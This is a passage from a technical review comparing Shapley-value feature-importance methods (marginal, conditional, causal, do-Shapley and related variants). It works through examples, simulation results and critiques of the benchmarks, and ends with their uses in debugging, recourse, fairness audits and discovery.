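where $Y$ is the real outcome, such as the number of bikes that customers rent. Causal Shapley values have the model's output $f(X)$ in place of $Y$.

The difference matters most when a model uses features that don't cause the outcome. In the example of the teacher who estimates study time from grades, the grades get causal Shapley credit but have a do-Shapley value of zero. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which causal Shapley values assign negative importance to a *suppressor*, a feature that helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. The paper calls this negative importance false. It is false as a description of the feature's effect on the outcome, but the model does subtract the feature.

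*FADO* compares do-Shapley values with causal Shapley values on five families of simulated causal systems. Both methods had the true causal model, but do-Shapley values had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the true effects of the features on the outcome, while the correlations for causal Shapley values were 0.52 to 0.77.

Explaining the outcome also requires more assumptions. *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026), which presents a score for dividing up the effects of several actions on an outcome, lists the standard ones. For instance, the interventions must be well defined, the measured background variables must account for whatever influences both the actions and the outcome, and the data must include every combination of actions for every kind of case.

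The do-Shapley values of a case add up to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$, which usually differs from the gap between the actual outcome and the average. Suppose customers rent 700 bikes on a day when the features would lead us to expect 650, and the yearly average is 500. The features' do-Shapley values then add up to 150 bikes, leaving 50 unexplained. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) proves that these 50 are the do-Shapley value of the outcome's own noise, if that noise is additive and no hidden cause influences both the outcome and a feature.

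### One structural model for every set

Parafita and colleagues were mainly concerned with making do-Shapley values practical. The traditional way to calculate $v(S)$ is to derive a formula that contains only observable quantities. In their example, age influences education, and both influence seniority and salary. The expected salary after setting education to $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(e)] = \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid e, A]\bigr]$$

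where $A$ is age. Someone then has to train a model for the inner expectation and average it over ages. Every set $S$ can need its own formula and its own models, and 20 features have more than a million sets.

Parafita and colleagues train a single structural causal model instead:

1. Draw the graph, including any hidden common causes.
2. Give each variable a trainable equation, and train them all until the model reproduces the joint distribution of the data.
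3. For any set $S$, fix its features at their actual values, generate the other variables from the trained equations, and average the outcome.

If $v(S)$ is identifiable, the graph and the joint distribution determine it, so a trained structural model that matches both gives the correct value even if its equations are not the true ones. Noise-based importances can differ between structural models that match both.

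To test this, Parafita and colleagues simulated 30 datasets from a known system and compared the estimates with the true do-Shapley values. Models that reproduced the data better also gave more accurate estimates. A linear structural model did poorly at both, while flexible neural networks did well, even when one common cause was hidden. The researchers supplied the correct graph each time, and they acknowledge that the method is sensitive to errors in the graph.

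They also found a way to avoid calculating some sets. If season affects rentals only through temperature, then setting the season changes nothing once we have set the temperature, so $v(\{\text{season, temperature}\}) = v(\{\text{temperature}\})$. Their algorithm removes such redundant features from each set and stores the result for reuse. On random graphs with up to 20 features, it was about ten times as fast as calculating every set afresh and twice as fast as storage alone. The gain was smaller in a run with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, where explaining one case took 21 minutes, compared with 25 for storage alone. The average error was 0.00027.

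### Grouping sets that share a value

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) turned this shortcut into an exact method. The method groups all feature sets whose interventional values are equal because of the graph's structure. Each group has a smallest set, which has no redundant features, and a largest set, which adds every feature that the smallest set cuts off from the outcome.

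In the chain season → temperature → rentals, the four sets form three groups: the empty set, season alone, and the two sets that contain temperature. Writing $v_0$, $v_s$ and $v_t$ for their values, the do-Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{season}} = \tfrac12(v_s - v_0), \qquad \phi_{\text{temperature}} = v_t - \tfrac12(v_s + v_0)$$

A chain of ten features has 1,024 sets but only 11 groups, counting the empty set. The algorithm starts from the full set and moves to smaller ones, visiting only the largest set of each group. Its running time is proportional to the number of groups, $r$, which ranges from about $d$ to $2^d$ for $d$ features.

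Witter and colleagues counted the groups for 156 tabular datasets and found that $r$ was often far below $2^d$. When $r$ is still too large, the analyst can limit the number of evaluations, and the algorithm uses each one on a new group. As the limit approached $r$, the error fell several orders of magnitude below that of standard estimators. With $r$ evaluations, only rounding error remained, while the standard estimators were still inexact with twice as many.

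These figures concern the computation, not the accuracy of the causal model, because Witter and colleagues learned a graph and equations from each dataset and treated the result as the truth. They leave the effect of a wrong graph to future work.

The savings also depend on what the analyst wants to explain. If every feature influences the target directly, no set is redundant and $r = 2^d$. This is usually the case when the target is the output of a trained model that uses all its features. Both shortcuts therefore help more with real outcomes, which may have few direct causes, than with models. Scale remains a problem for models, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* notes that Heskes and colleagues demonstrated causal Shapley values on only seven features.

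Hidden causes can make $v(S)$ unidentifiable for some feature sets $S$. Parafita and colleagues checked each set as it came up and had to abandon the calculation if one failed. Witter and colleagues prove that the do-Shapley values are all identifiable if and only if $v(\{j\})$ is identifiable for every feature $j$. For 20 features, this means 20 checks before any training begins.

### Taking the graph from experts

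Breuer, Sauter and colleagues (2024) argue in *CAGE* that inferring a fully specified causal model with all its confounders is hardly realistic. Like causal Shapley values, their method relies on an expert's ordering of groups of features, but it measures how much each feature improves a model's accuracy over a whole dataset.

Breuer and colleagues tested CAGE on three simulated datasets with known causal graphs. In one, two features completely determined a third, which had the largest coefficient in the equation for the outcome. For a linear regression, a method without causal information ranked the third feature first, while CAGE ranked it last. Breuer and colleagues connect this result with a rule that causally irrelevant features get zero importance. But the third feature isn't irrelevant in their sense, since setting it would change the outcome.

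Breuer and colleagues also applied CAGE to about 1,500 people in an Alzheimer's study, using a graph based on medical research. The importances differed little from those of the method without causal information. They suggest that the models may not have learned the causal structure, or that the partial ordering left out too much of it. Hidden common causes are also possible, they say, because the mechanisms of the disease are poorly understood. They could not settle the matter because the true importances are unknown for real data.

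### Learning the graph from the data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to do without an expert. Their method has four steps:

1. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, connects every pair of variables and then removes the connection between any two that are independent given some of the others. It directs the remaining arrows where the pattern of independence allows.
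2. A second algorithm, IDA, considers the graphs that are still possible and estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths gives a total effect $W_i$ of feature $i$ on the outcome.
3. Interventional sampling gives a Shapley value for each feature, with linear equations and Gaussian noise for the features downstream.
4. The method multiplies each Shapley value by $|W_i| / \sum_j |W_j|$ and rescales the products so that they add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$.

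The last step is hard to justify, because the Shapley values already reflect how strongly each feature affects the output. Suppose two independent features have effects of 2 and 1 on the outcome, the model is $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, and both features are 1 unit above their averages. Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values are all (2, 1). Causal SHAP multiplies them by 2/3 and 1/3 and rescales the products to (2.4, 0.6). The weighting also mixes two targets, because the weights describe effects on the real outcome while the Shapley values describe the model.

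Their first test has this problem. In simulated data, smoking and stress raise both the risk of lung cancer and coffee drinking, and coffee has no effect on the risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee an importance of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero. Ng and colleagues used the SHAP values of a model without coffee as the true importances of smoking and stress. Measured against these values, Causal SHAP had an error of 0.017, compared with 1.64 for the next best method. (The paper labels these figures root mean squared errors, but they match sums of squared errors.) But these values describe a different model from the one the methods had to explain. If the original model used coffee, an importance of zero is wrong for that model, even though coffee doesn't cause cancer in the simulation.

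On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how quickly a random forest's predictions improved. Causal SHAP and the best other method both scored 0.859 on data about irritable bowel syndrome. On data about colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP scored 0.627 and KernelSHAP scored 0.626. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. The graph search took only 0.26 seconds on the first dataset, compared with 366 seconds for the Shapley values, but it assumes that there are no hidden variables.

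### Learning to predict intervention effects

*FADO* (November 2026) replaces the search for a graph with training on simulated causal systems whose effects are known. The user gives the network a table with a column marked as the outcome. For each other column, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, the network predicts

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y}$$

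where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. There is no predictive model to explain, so $\tau$ describes only the real outcome.

The researchers trained the network on tables from 11 families of causal systems, some of them with hidden common causes. They then compared its predictions with the true effects in 500 new systems of each kind. The table shows the correlations for systems with five features:

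| Method | Linear, Gaussian noise | Linear, other noise | Polynomial | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FADO* | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Effects calculated from a PC graph were no closer to the truth than SHAP values, even though SHAP was not designed to estimate these effects. This gives reason to doubt Causal SHAP, which also starts with the PC algorithm.

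Training on many systems doesn't make an unidentifiable effect identifiable. When several systems fit the same table, the network can at best average their effects, weighted by how common each system was in training. Suppose a feature and the outcome are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, and both causal directions were equally common in training. If the feature is the cause, $\tau$ is 1.6, and if the outcome is the cause, $\tau$ is 0. The network's best estimate is the average, 0.8, which is wrong in both cases. With hidden common causes, do-Shapley values computed from the true model did better than the network, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with the network's 0.80.

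The test systems also came from the same families as the training systems. Real data were harder. One test used data from a marketing experiment that assigned e-mails at random, with an added column equal to the outcome plus noise. The network estimated an effect of 1.03 for this column, although changing it could not affect the outcome, and −0.01 for the e-mail. Across 124 randomised trials without such a column, its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for a rival network whose input identified the treatment column.

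*FADO*'s error estimates are more useful for comparing features than as guarantees. Larger estimates went with larger actual errors, but in linear systems with unidentifiable effects, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect of a genuine cause only about 25% of the time.

### What a wrong graph costs

Few papers measure how importances change when the graph is wrong. The most detailed test is the simulation of developing cells in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Reversing arrows among the driving genes did the most damage, and reversing half of them lowered the score for finding those genes from 98 to 62. Removing arrows lowered it to 93 when a quarter were missing, 90 when half were and 70 when three quarters were. Adding false arrows had almost no effect. Errors among background genes that played no part in development also hardly mattered, even when they affected three quarters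 of the arrows.

Extra arrows may no longer be harmless when a method doesn't fit a strength to each one. In the exclusive-or example, an arrow of zero strength completely changed the asymmetric Shapley values.

Marginal importances avoid the choice of a graph, but reading them as effects of the real features amounts to assuming that no feature influences another. We can compare this assumption with a wrong arrow in the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ at (1, 1.4). The marginal credit for $X_1$ is 1, and the table shows how far each method is from the correct causal value:

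| True graph | Correct causal credit for $X_1$ | Error with a wrong arrow | Error with marginal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to X_2$ | 1.80 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| $X_2 \to X_1$ | 0.44 | 1.36 | 0.56 |
| Hidden common cause only | 1.00 | 0.80 or 0.56 | 0 |

A reversed arrow does more harm here than a missing one, as it did in the cell simulation. But if an analyst knows that one of the two arrows exists and guesses which one correctly more than half the time, following her guess gives a smaller error on average than using marginal values. Marginal values only limit how large the error can get. They also correctly describe the model's inputs under every graph, whereas a causal value from a wrong graph may describe neither the inputs nor the features.

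An analyst who is unsure of the graph can calculate the importances under each plausible graph and report the range. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more gradual check for methods that restrict the order of features. It gives each feature a weight that makes it tend to join earlier or later, within the orders the graph allows. An extreme weight can act like an extra arrow, so varying the weight shows how much a feature's credit depends on an order the graph leaves open. But no weight can remove or reverse an arrow the analyst has drawn, so the check can't reveal a wrong arrow, which is the most damaging kind of mistake.

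## What counts as a faithful importance, and what the tests show

An importance is *faithful* if it describes its target accurately, and people want importances to describe three different targets. Suppose the rental firm's model adds 20 bikes to its forecast for each degree of temperature and ignores the season. How much does it matter that a January day falls in winter rather than summer?

- For *the model's function*, it doesn't matter at all. Overwriting the season in the data file changes no forecast.
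- For *the model fed by real-world features*, it matters a good deal. If it were summer, the air would be 16 degrees warmer and the forecast 320 bikes higher.
- For *the real-world outcome*, it might matter even more. Customers might rent 500 more bikes, because summer also brings tourists, whom the model doesn't take into account.

An importance that is exactly right about one target can be badly wrong about another. Marginal importances describe the model's function, causal Shapley values describe the model fed by real-world features, and do-Shapley values describe the outcome. Conditional importances measure what we learn about the output from knowing a feature's value, rather than the feature's effect on it.

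### Credit for an input that the model ignores

Defenders of marginal importances can point out that deleting the season column changes none of the forecasts, even for days unlike any in the data. Giving season credit would lead an engineer to look for code that uses season, when there is none. The credit would also depend on the local climate, so season would get less in Singapore, where the temperature hardly varies over the year, even though the firm runs the same program there.

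The causal side replies that this zero hides root causes. It gives the season the same importance as a column of random numbers, even though the season moves the forecast by hundreds of bikes. A lender could also use this to its advantage by dropping race from the inputs, keeping the postcode, and truthfully reporting that race has no marginal importance.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this the debate over *indirect influence*. They contrast Adler and colleagues, who measure a feature's influence by the information it carries, even if the model gets that information through other inputs, with Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit an input that can't change the output. Kumar and colleagues see problems with both marginal and conditional sampling. Marginal sampling runs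 the model on impossible inputs, while conditional sampling requires a model of how the features are related, and its results depend on which features the analyst chooses to list.

The dependence on the list can affect a fairness audit. Suppose a model reads two independent features, $A$ and a sensitive feature $B$. Holding either one alone leaves the expected output where it was, and holding both moves it by 12 points, so each gets 6. The auditor then lists a further feature, $C$, which $B$ determines completely and which the model ignores. The formulas of Kumar and colleagues give the conditional values in the second row of this table, and the same method gives the other rows:

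| Rule | $A$ | $B$ (sensitive) | $C$ (copy of $B$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, $C$ not listed | 6 | 6 | – |
| Conditional, all orders | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional, $B$ before $C$ | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal or causal, all orders | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Listing a redundant column cuts the credit of the sensitive feature from 6 points to 2, although the model is the same. Asymmetric Shapley values, which put causes before effects, don't leave $A$ and $B$ with their original values in this example, although Kumar and colleagues write that they would. $A$ still gains because two of the three orders with $B$ before $C$ also have $B$ before $A$. Causal Shapley values do keep the original values, because setting a copy has no effect on its cause, but they need a causal graph and can also run the model on impossible inputs.

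### What the referees asked

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper on causal Shapley values by Heskes and colleagues, one of the four referees asked why it makes sense to intervene on the features we hold in. Other versions of SHAP hold features out to simulate how the model behaves without them, and the referee saw no reason to intervene on the rest. The referee allowed that a good answer might exist but declined to raise the paper's score, mainly because the paper didn't answer the question.

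There is an answer for only one of the targets. Setting the season to winter on a January day doesn't change the day, which is already in winter, but only what we compare it with. Marginal sampling draws the missing temperatures from the whole year, while the intervention draws them from winters. We need the winter temperatures to measure how winter affected the forecast, including by cooling the air, but not to measure the effect of the number in the season cell.

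Another referee thought the two camps were answering different questions. On this view, Janzing and colleagues, who had defended marginal sampling, wanted to understand an algorithm rather than causal relations in the real world. Their result that interventional sampling reduces to marginal sampling depends on separating real features from the inputs that carry their values. The referee therefore saw no use for two names, "causal" and "interventional", for the same operation applied to different things.

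The other two referees disagreed. One recommended a clear rejection because Heskes and colleagues had tested only one kind of model on one dataset with seven features. This referee also asked why anyone should trust the causal values for the two bike-rental days over the asymmetric ones. The temperature was about the same on both days, so the difference between the forecasts should come from the season, yet the causal values gave the season less credit than the asymmetric values did. The other referee called it the best paper they had read in a while. In summing up the discussion, the area chair asked for complex cases in which the root cause alone should *not* get the credit. One such case is a refused loan applicant who can't change the root cause but can change something downstream of it.

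### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues had already argued that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. They distinguished being "true to the model" from being "true to the data", and tried both kinds of value on three problems.

For the first, Chen and colleagues used health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index, so the marginal value of body-mass index was zero. Conditional values gave it credit because it is correlated with the other features, and the credit of those features fell when the researchers included it in the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature its developers had excluded, but concede that a simple check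 of correlations could too.

This example has no known right answer, and Chen and colleagues didn't compute causal values. If body fat drives both waist circumference and body-mass index, and neither influences the other, an intervention on the index alone would not change waist circumference. The index's causal value would then be zero, like its marginal value.

The loan test did include a way to measure success. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset the top feature to its average, then the next, and so on for up to ten features. They then measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

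But this test favors the marginal ranking by construction. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a linear function of the inputs, so resetting feature $i$ to its average $\mu_i$ lowers them by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. This is the feature's marginal Shapley value, so ranking by marginal value picks the most effective resets. Each reset also changes only one feature, whereas a real applicant who closed several accounts or earned more would probably change other entries in her file as well.

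For the third problem, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. At every position in the list, the ranking by conditional value had included more of the 40 genes than the ranking by marginal value.

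Chen and colleagues also tried marginal values on an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to keep correlated genes together. These values found about as many of the 40 as conditional values on the Lasso did, and more than marginal values on the Lasso. Marginal values had done poorly on the Lasso mainly because the Lasso had dropped useful genes. Changing the model took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

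The gene test doesn't measure how well graph-respecting methods work. Chen and colleagues ran none, and their scoring would have penalised one. Real genes switch each other on and off. If a gene outside the 40 affects one of the 40, changing the outside gene would change the simulated response, so a causal method should give that gene credit. The scoring treats that credit as a mistake because it counts only direct causes as correct.

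### When the features are effects of the outcome

In the gene simulation, the features cause the outcome. In medical diagnosis it is often the other way round, because a disease causes its symptoms. *cc-Shapley* builds its main example on this. A clinic measures patients' blood glucose $G$ to find out whether they have diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), but the patients have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. With $C$ for the carbohydrates they ate and $U$ for noise,

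$$G := 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here 15% of patients have diabetes, $C$ has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, $U$ has a standard deviation of 10, and both are Gaussian. From this we can work out the best possible model. It predicts diabetes with probability

$$f(C, G) = \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model subtracts $0.4\,C$ because that is what breakfast added to the reading.

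Take a patient with a reading of 130 after a breakfast of 100. Without diabetes we would expect a reading of 125, and with diabetes 165. The model therefore all but rules out diabetes, and its prediction is 0.15 below the average. The values for this patient, rounded to two decimals, are:

| Rule | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| Conditional | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Causal | −0.19 | +0.04 |
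| Asymmetric | 0 | −0.15 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.06 |

The marginal value correctly describes the function, because a larger number in the breakfast cell lowers the predicted risk. The causal value of −0.19 is harder to interpret, because if the patient really ate more, her glucose would rise by the amount the model subtracts, and her predicted risk would on average stay the same. The −0.19 comes entirely from the order in which we set the glucose first. With the reading fixed at 130 and breakfast left random, the average predicted risk is 38%, and adding the large breakfast brings it close to zero.

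So a causal Shapley value can be far from zero even when changing the feature would not affect the expected prediction. The −0.19, for example, is not evidence that big breakfasts protect against diabetes.

Do-Shapley values avoid this mistake but also assign glucose zero importance, because changing a symptom doesn't change the disease. Noise-based importances for the outcome are zero for the same reason. These zeros are correct as causal effects, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement indicates diabetes.

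*cc-Shapley* therefore proposes a hybrid. It observes the feature of interest and intervenes on the others. The contribution of feature $j$ to a set $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

and the usual Shapley weights average these contributions. Breakfast gets zero because it is unrelated to diabetes, and setting the glucose by hand cannot create a relation. Observing the glucose can. Glucose is a *collider*, a variable with two causes, here breakfast and diabetes. Once we know the reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it already explains the high glucose. The method has a price, since its values no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

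Asymmetric values also give breakfast zero in this example. *cc-Shapley* objects that they treat similar chains differently. A feature gets credit if it causes the outcome through an intermediate variable, but it gets none if the outcome affects it through an intermediate variable, because that variable comes first in the ordering.

The paper's experiments don't show that the hybrid is the right measure. One experiment used 3,000 random linear models with eight features each to compare the association between a feature and the outcome before and after observing or intervening on a second feature. When the second feature was mostly a collider, observing it usually changed the association a great deal, but intervening on it did not. However, the experiment used the simple association as its benchmark, and the hybrid provably reduces to that association whenever the second feature influences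 neither the outcome nor the first feature.

Another experiment used measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while the new ones were positive. Again, the only check was whether the values agreed with the simple association.

### When should an importance be zero?

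Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, approach the problem by asking when a feature is irrelevant. They describe several answers:

- The model's output never depends on the feature.
- The feature carries no information about the outcome, either by itself or beyond what the other features provide.
- Dropping the feature doesn't raise the lowest error that a given class of models can reach.
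- Setting the feature doesn't change the distribution of the outcome.

They simulated ten mechanisms with 18 features each. Twelve features were pure noise, and the other six had a deliberate structure, such as interactions, near-copies or causal chains. They calculated most of the importances for the true function instead of a fitted model. For each method, they measured what share of the total importance fell on features that should have had none. They repeated this measurement for each definition of irrelevance, using the same importances each time.

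One mechanism had two chains of three features, with only the last feature in each chain feeding directly into the outcome. SAGE, a method that uses Shapley values to divide up a model's accuracy, assigned importance to the earlier features. Raskutti and colleagues say it performed worse here than all the other methods, but their table lists the earlier features as causally relevant because changing them would change the outcome. By that definition, it was correct to assign them importance.

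Another mechanism used pairs of nearly identical features, and the outcome depended on the average of each pair. Permutation importance gave both members high scores. A method that retrains the model without the feature being scored gave both low scores, because the other member could replace it. The table classes one member of each pair as causally irrelevant. That looks like a mistake, because the outcome equation includes both, so setting either one to a different value would change the outcome.

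None of the methods in the simulations used a causal graph, but Raskutti and colleagues do prove that a feature's causal Shapley value is zero if setting the feature never changes the expected output, whatever other features we have already set. Checking the feature by itself isn't enough, because in the exclusive-or example, setting either input alone doesn't change the expected output, yet both get credit.

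The reverse doesn't hold, because contributions can cancel. In the earlier chain, $X_2$ rises by 0.8 for each unit of $X_1$. If the model is $f = -0.8x_1 + 2x_2$, $X_1$ contributes $-0.8x_1 + 1.6x_1 = 0.8x_1$ when it comes first and $-0.8x_1$ when it comes second. Its causal Shapley value averages the two, so it is always zero, although the model uses $X_1$ and changing $X_1$ would change the output.

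### Benchmarks that assume their answer

Raskutti and colleagues warn against comparing methods that have different targets. Many experiments in this field do exactly that, and the winner is the method whose own definition served as the truth:

| Experiment | What counted as correct | Method it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Loan resets (Chen and colleagues) | The change when one input returns to its average | Marginal |
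| Linear models (Janzing and colleagues) | Coefficient times distance from the average | Marginal |
| Ten-feature simulation (Borgonovo and colleagues) | Conditional importance | Conditional |
| Four-feature simulation (Sun and colleagues) | Asymmetric values of the split-up features | DAG-SHAP |
| Random linear models (*cc-Shapley*) | A feature's association with the outcome by itself | cc-Shapley |

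Such experiments can still expose a bug or a poor approximation, and they can rank estimators of the same quantity. But we can't use them to choose which quantity to estimate, because someone who prefers a different one will reject the benchmark along with the method.

Real interventions would be more convincing. Researchers can check importances for the real-world outcome against randomised trials, as *FADO* did with 124 trials. They can check importances for the model's function by editing the inputs, which is conclusive, but marginal methods already work this way. Checking importances for the model fed by real-world features would require changing a feature in the world, measuring all the inputs again and rerunning the model. The rental firm can't change the season, so a controlled system such as a robot or a factory line would be more suitable.

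### SHAP tested inside a language model

With language models, researchers can also intervene by changing the model's internal activity directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expressed the activity in one layer as 32,768 features, only a few of which were active at a time.

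They trained two small classifiers, known as probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. One was a logistic regression and the other a neural network. They then used SHAP to assign each feature an importance for the probe's prediction. To find each feature's actual effect, they increased its activity inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

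Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP values and the size of the effects was only 0.26 for the logistic regression and 0.28 for the neural network. The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero. For the neural network, SHAP agreed much better with two other attribution methods, and the correlations among the three were between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that any of them finds the features with real effects.

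That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2. A probe can predict a review's sentiment from features that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word, so SHAP could be perfectly faithful to the probe and still fail the test.

The near-zero correlation for direction also has a simpler explanation, at least for the logistic regression. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 reviews. This average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the sign of the difference is mostly due to chance. The weight alone doesn't depend on this difference, and its correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41.

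They also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it scored 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The low score may also arise because rarely active features average near zero, so an inactive one is close to its average and has a small SHAP value.

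We can't use the experiment to choose between marginal and graph-respecting methods. Changing one of these features doesn't change the others in its layer, so marginal and interventional sampling are the same.

Researchers often confuse a probe with the model it reads from, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) devote much of their argument in *Position* to errors of this kind. An accurate probe shows that we can read a concept from a model's activity, but not that changing the concept would change what the model does. They ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which interventions define it, and which other explanations their evidence leaves open, a rule that would also benefit work on feature importances.

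### Does an explanation need a causal ground truth?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper with the same short title, goes further. Karimi argues that explanations have a ground truth, namely the true causal model of the system in question, whereas many researchers blame the field's disagreements on the lack of one. According to the paper's two theorems, we can answer all six of the main questions people ask about data, models and decisions if we have the true structural causal model, but we will get at least one wrong with any other model.

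Both theorems depend heavily on how Karimi sets up the problem. The paper defines an accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the true model's answers are accurate by definition. It also assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which nearly amounts to assuming that a wrong model must get at least one of them wrong. Karimi replies that the result is an ideal and not a tautology. Statisticians likewise measure real classifiers against the best possible one, although they rarely have it.

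The ideal is useful for two of the three targets. Saying that a forecast was low *because it was winter*, or that a treatment would help, is a claim about the world, and only a causal model of the world can make it true or false. But questions about a model's function concern a different causal system, the program. Karimi assigns questions about feature weights and internal workings to the program's causal model, which the program's owner already has. A marginal importance can therefore meet Karimi's standard without a graph of the features.

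Karimi also concedes that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the amount of causal knowledge required depends on the user's aim. Chen and colleagues had argued something similar six years earlier. Karimi expects causal explanations to hold up better when circumstances change, because usually only one mechanism changes at a time. This is plausible, but Karimi supports it with a general principle, not with a comparison of importances before and after a change.

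### Debugging, recourse, discrimination and discovery

A developer who is debugging a model usually wants to know about the function it computes. Marginal perturbation imitates a faulty thermometer, which puts a wrong number in the temperature cell and leaves the humidity cell unchanged. In the rental model that also uses humidity, a thermometer that reads one degree too high adds 20 bikes to the forecast. A day that really is one degree warmer adds 23, because the humidity falls. A developer who wants to know how forecasts will change in a heatwave needs the second number.

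People can misuse feature importances even when the perturbation is right. Kumar and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. In another study, managers declared a model useful as soon as they saw that its most important features matched their intuition.

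*Recourse* means advice about how to get a better decision. Shapley values are poorly suited to it, whichever perturbation we choose. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, so her input has a Shapley value of +2. She might conclude that raising $x$ would help, but she already has the highest possible score.

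A similar problem arises when a model multiplies independent features that each have mean zero. All the features then get the same Shapley value, whatever their sizes. For example, if $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. But raising $x_2$ by 0.1 would double the output, while raising $x_1$ by 0.1 would increase it by only 1%. For recourse, it is better to calculate the effect of the particular change the person is considering.

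That effect must include anything else the change causes, so recourse concerns how the model responds to features as they change in the real world. It may also concern the actual outcome. In the diabetes example, a drug that lowered the patient's glucose just before the test would lower her predicted risk without curing the disease. A bank would not want to recommend a change that improves an applicant's score but not her ability to repay.

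Proxy discrimination occurs when a model treats groups differently through inputs that stand in for a protected attribute. Marginal importances can't reveal it if the attribute isn't an input. An auditor who wants to look further has to choose among several definitions of fairness, which Raskutti and colleagues show correspond to different kinds of irrelevance. *Demographic parity* requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. *Counterfactual fairness*, in their version, requires that intervening on the attribute would not change the distribution of predictions. *Proxy fairness* requires that no feature carry information about the attribute beyond what the other features carry.

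These definitions can conflict. Suppose a hidden common cause links the protected attribute to an input, and the attribute influences nothing. Setting the attribute would then change no prediction, but predictions would still differ between groups, so the model would meet the causal definition but fail demographic parity. Under proxy fairness, an auditor who tests features one at a time could miss even the most obvious proxy. If a table contains both the postcode and an exact copy of it, neither column adds information once the other is known, so both pass the test even if they reveal everyone's race.

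In scientific discovery, the model is only a tool for learning about the outcome. A biologist looking for a *marker* still needs different importances from one looking for a *drug target*. A marker only has to be informative about the disease, as glucose is for diabetes, so conditional importances are suitable. A drug target has to affect the disease, and a do-Shapley value of zero would rightly exclude a mere symptom. Crediting the genes that control others, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* does, also helps find a target, but only if the causal graph is right.

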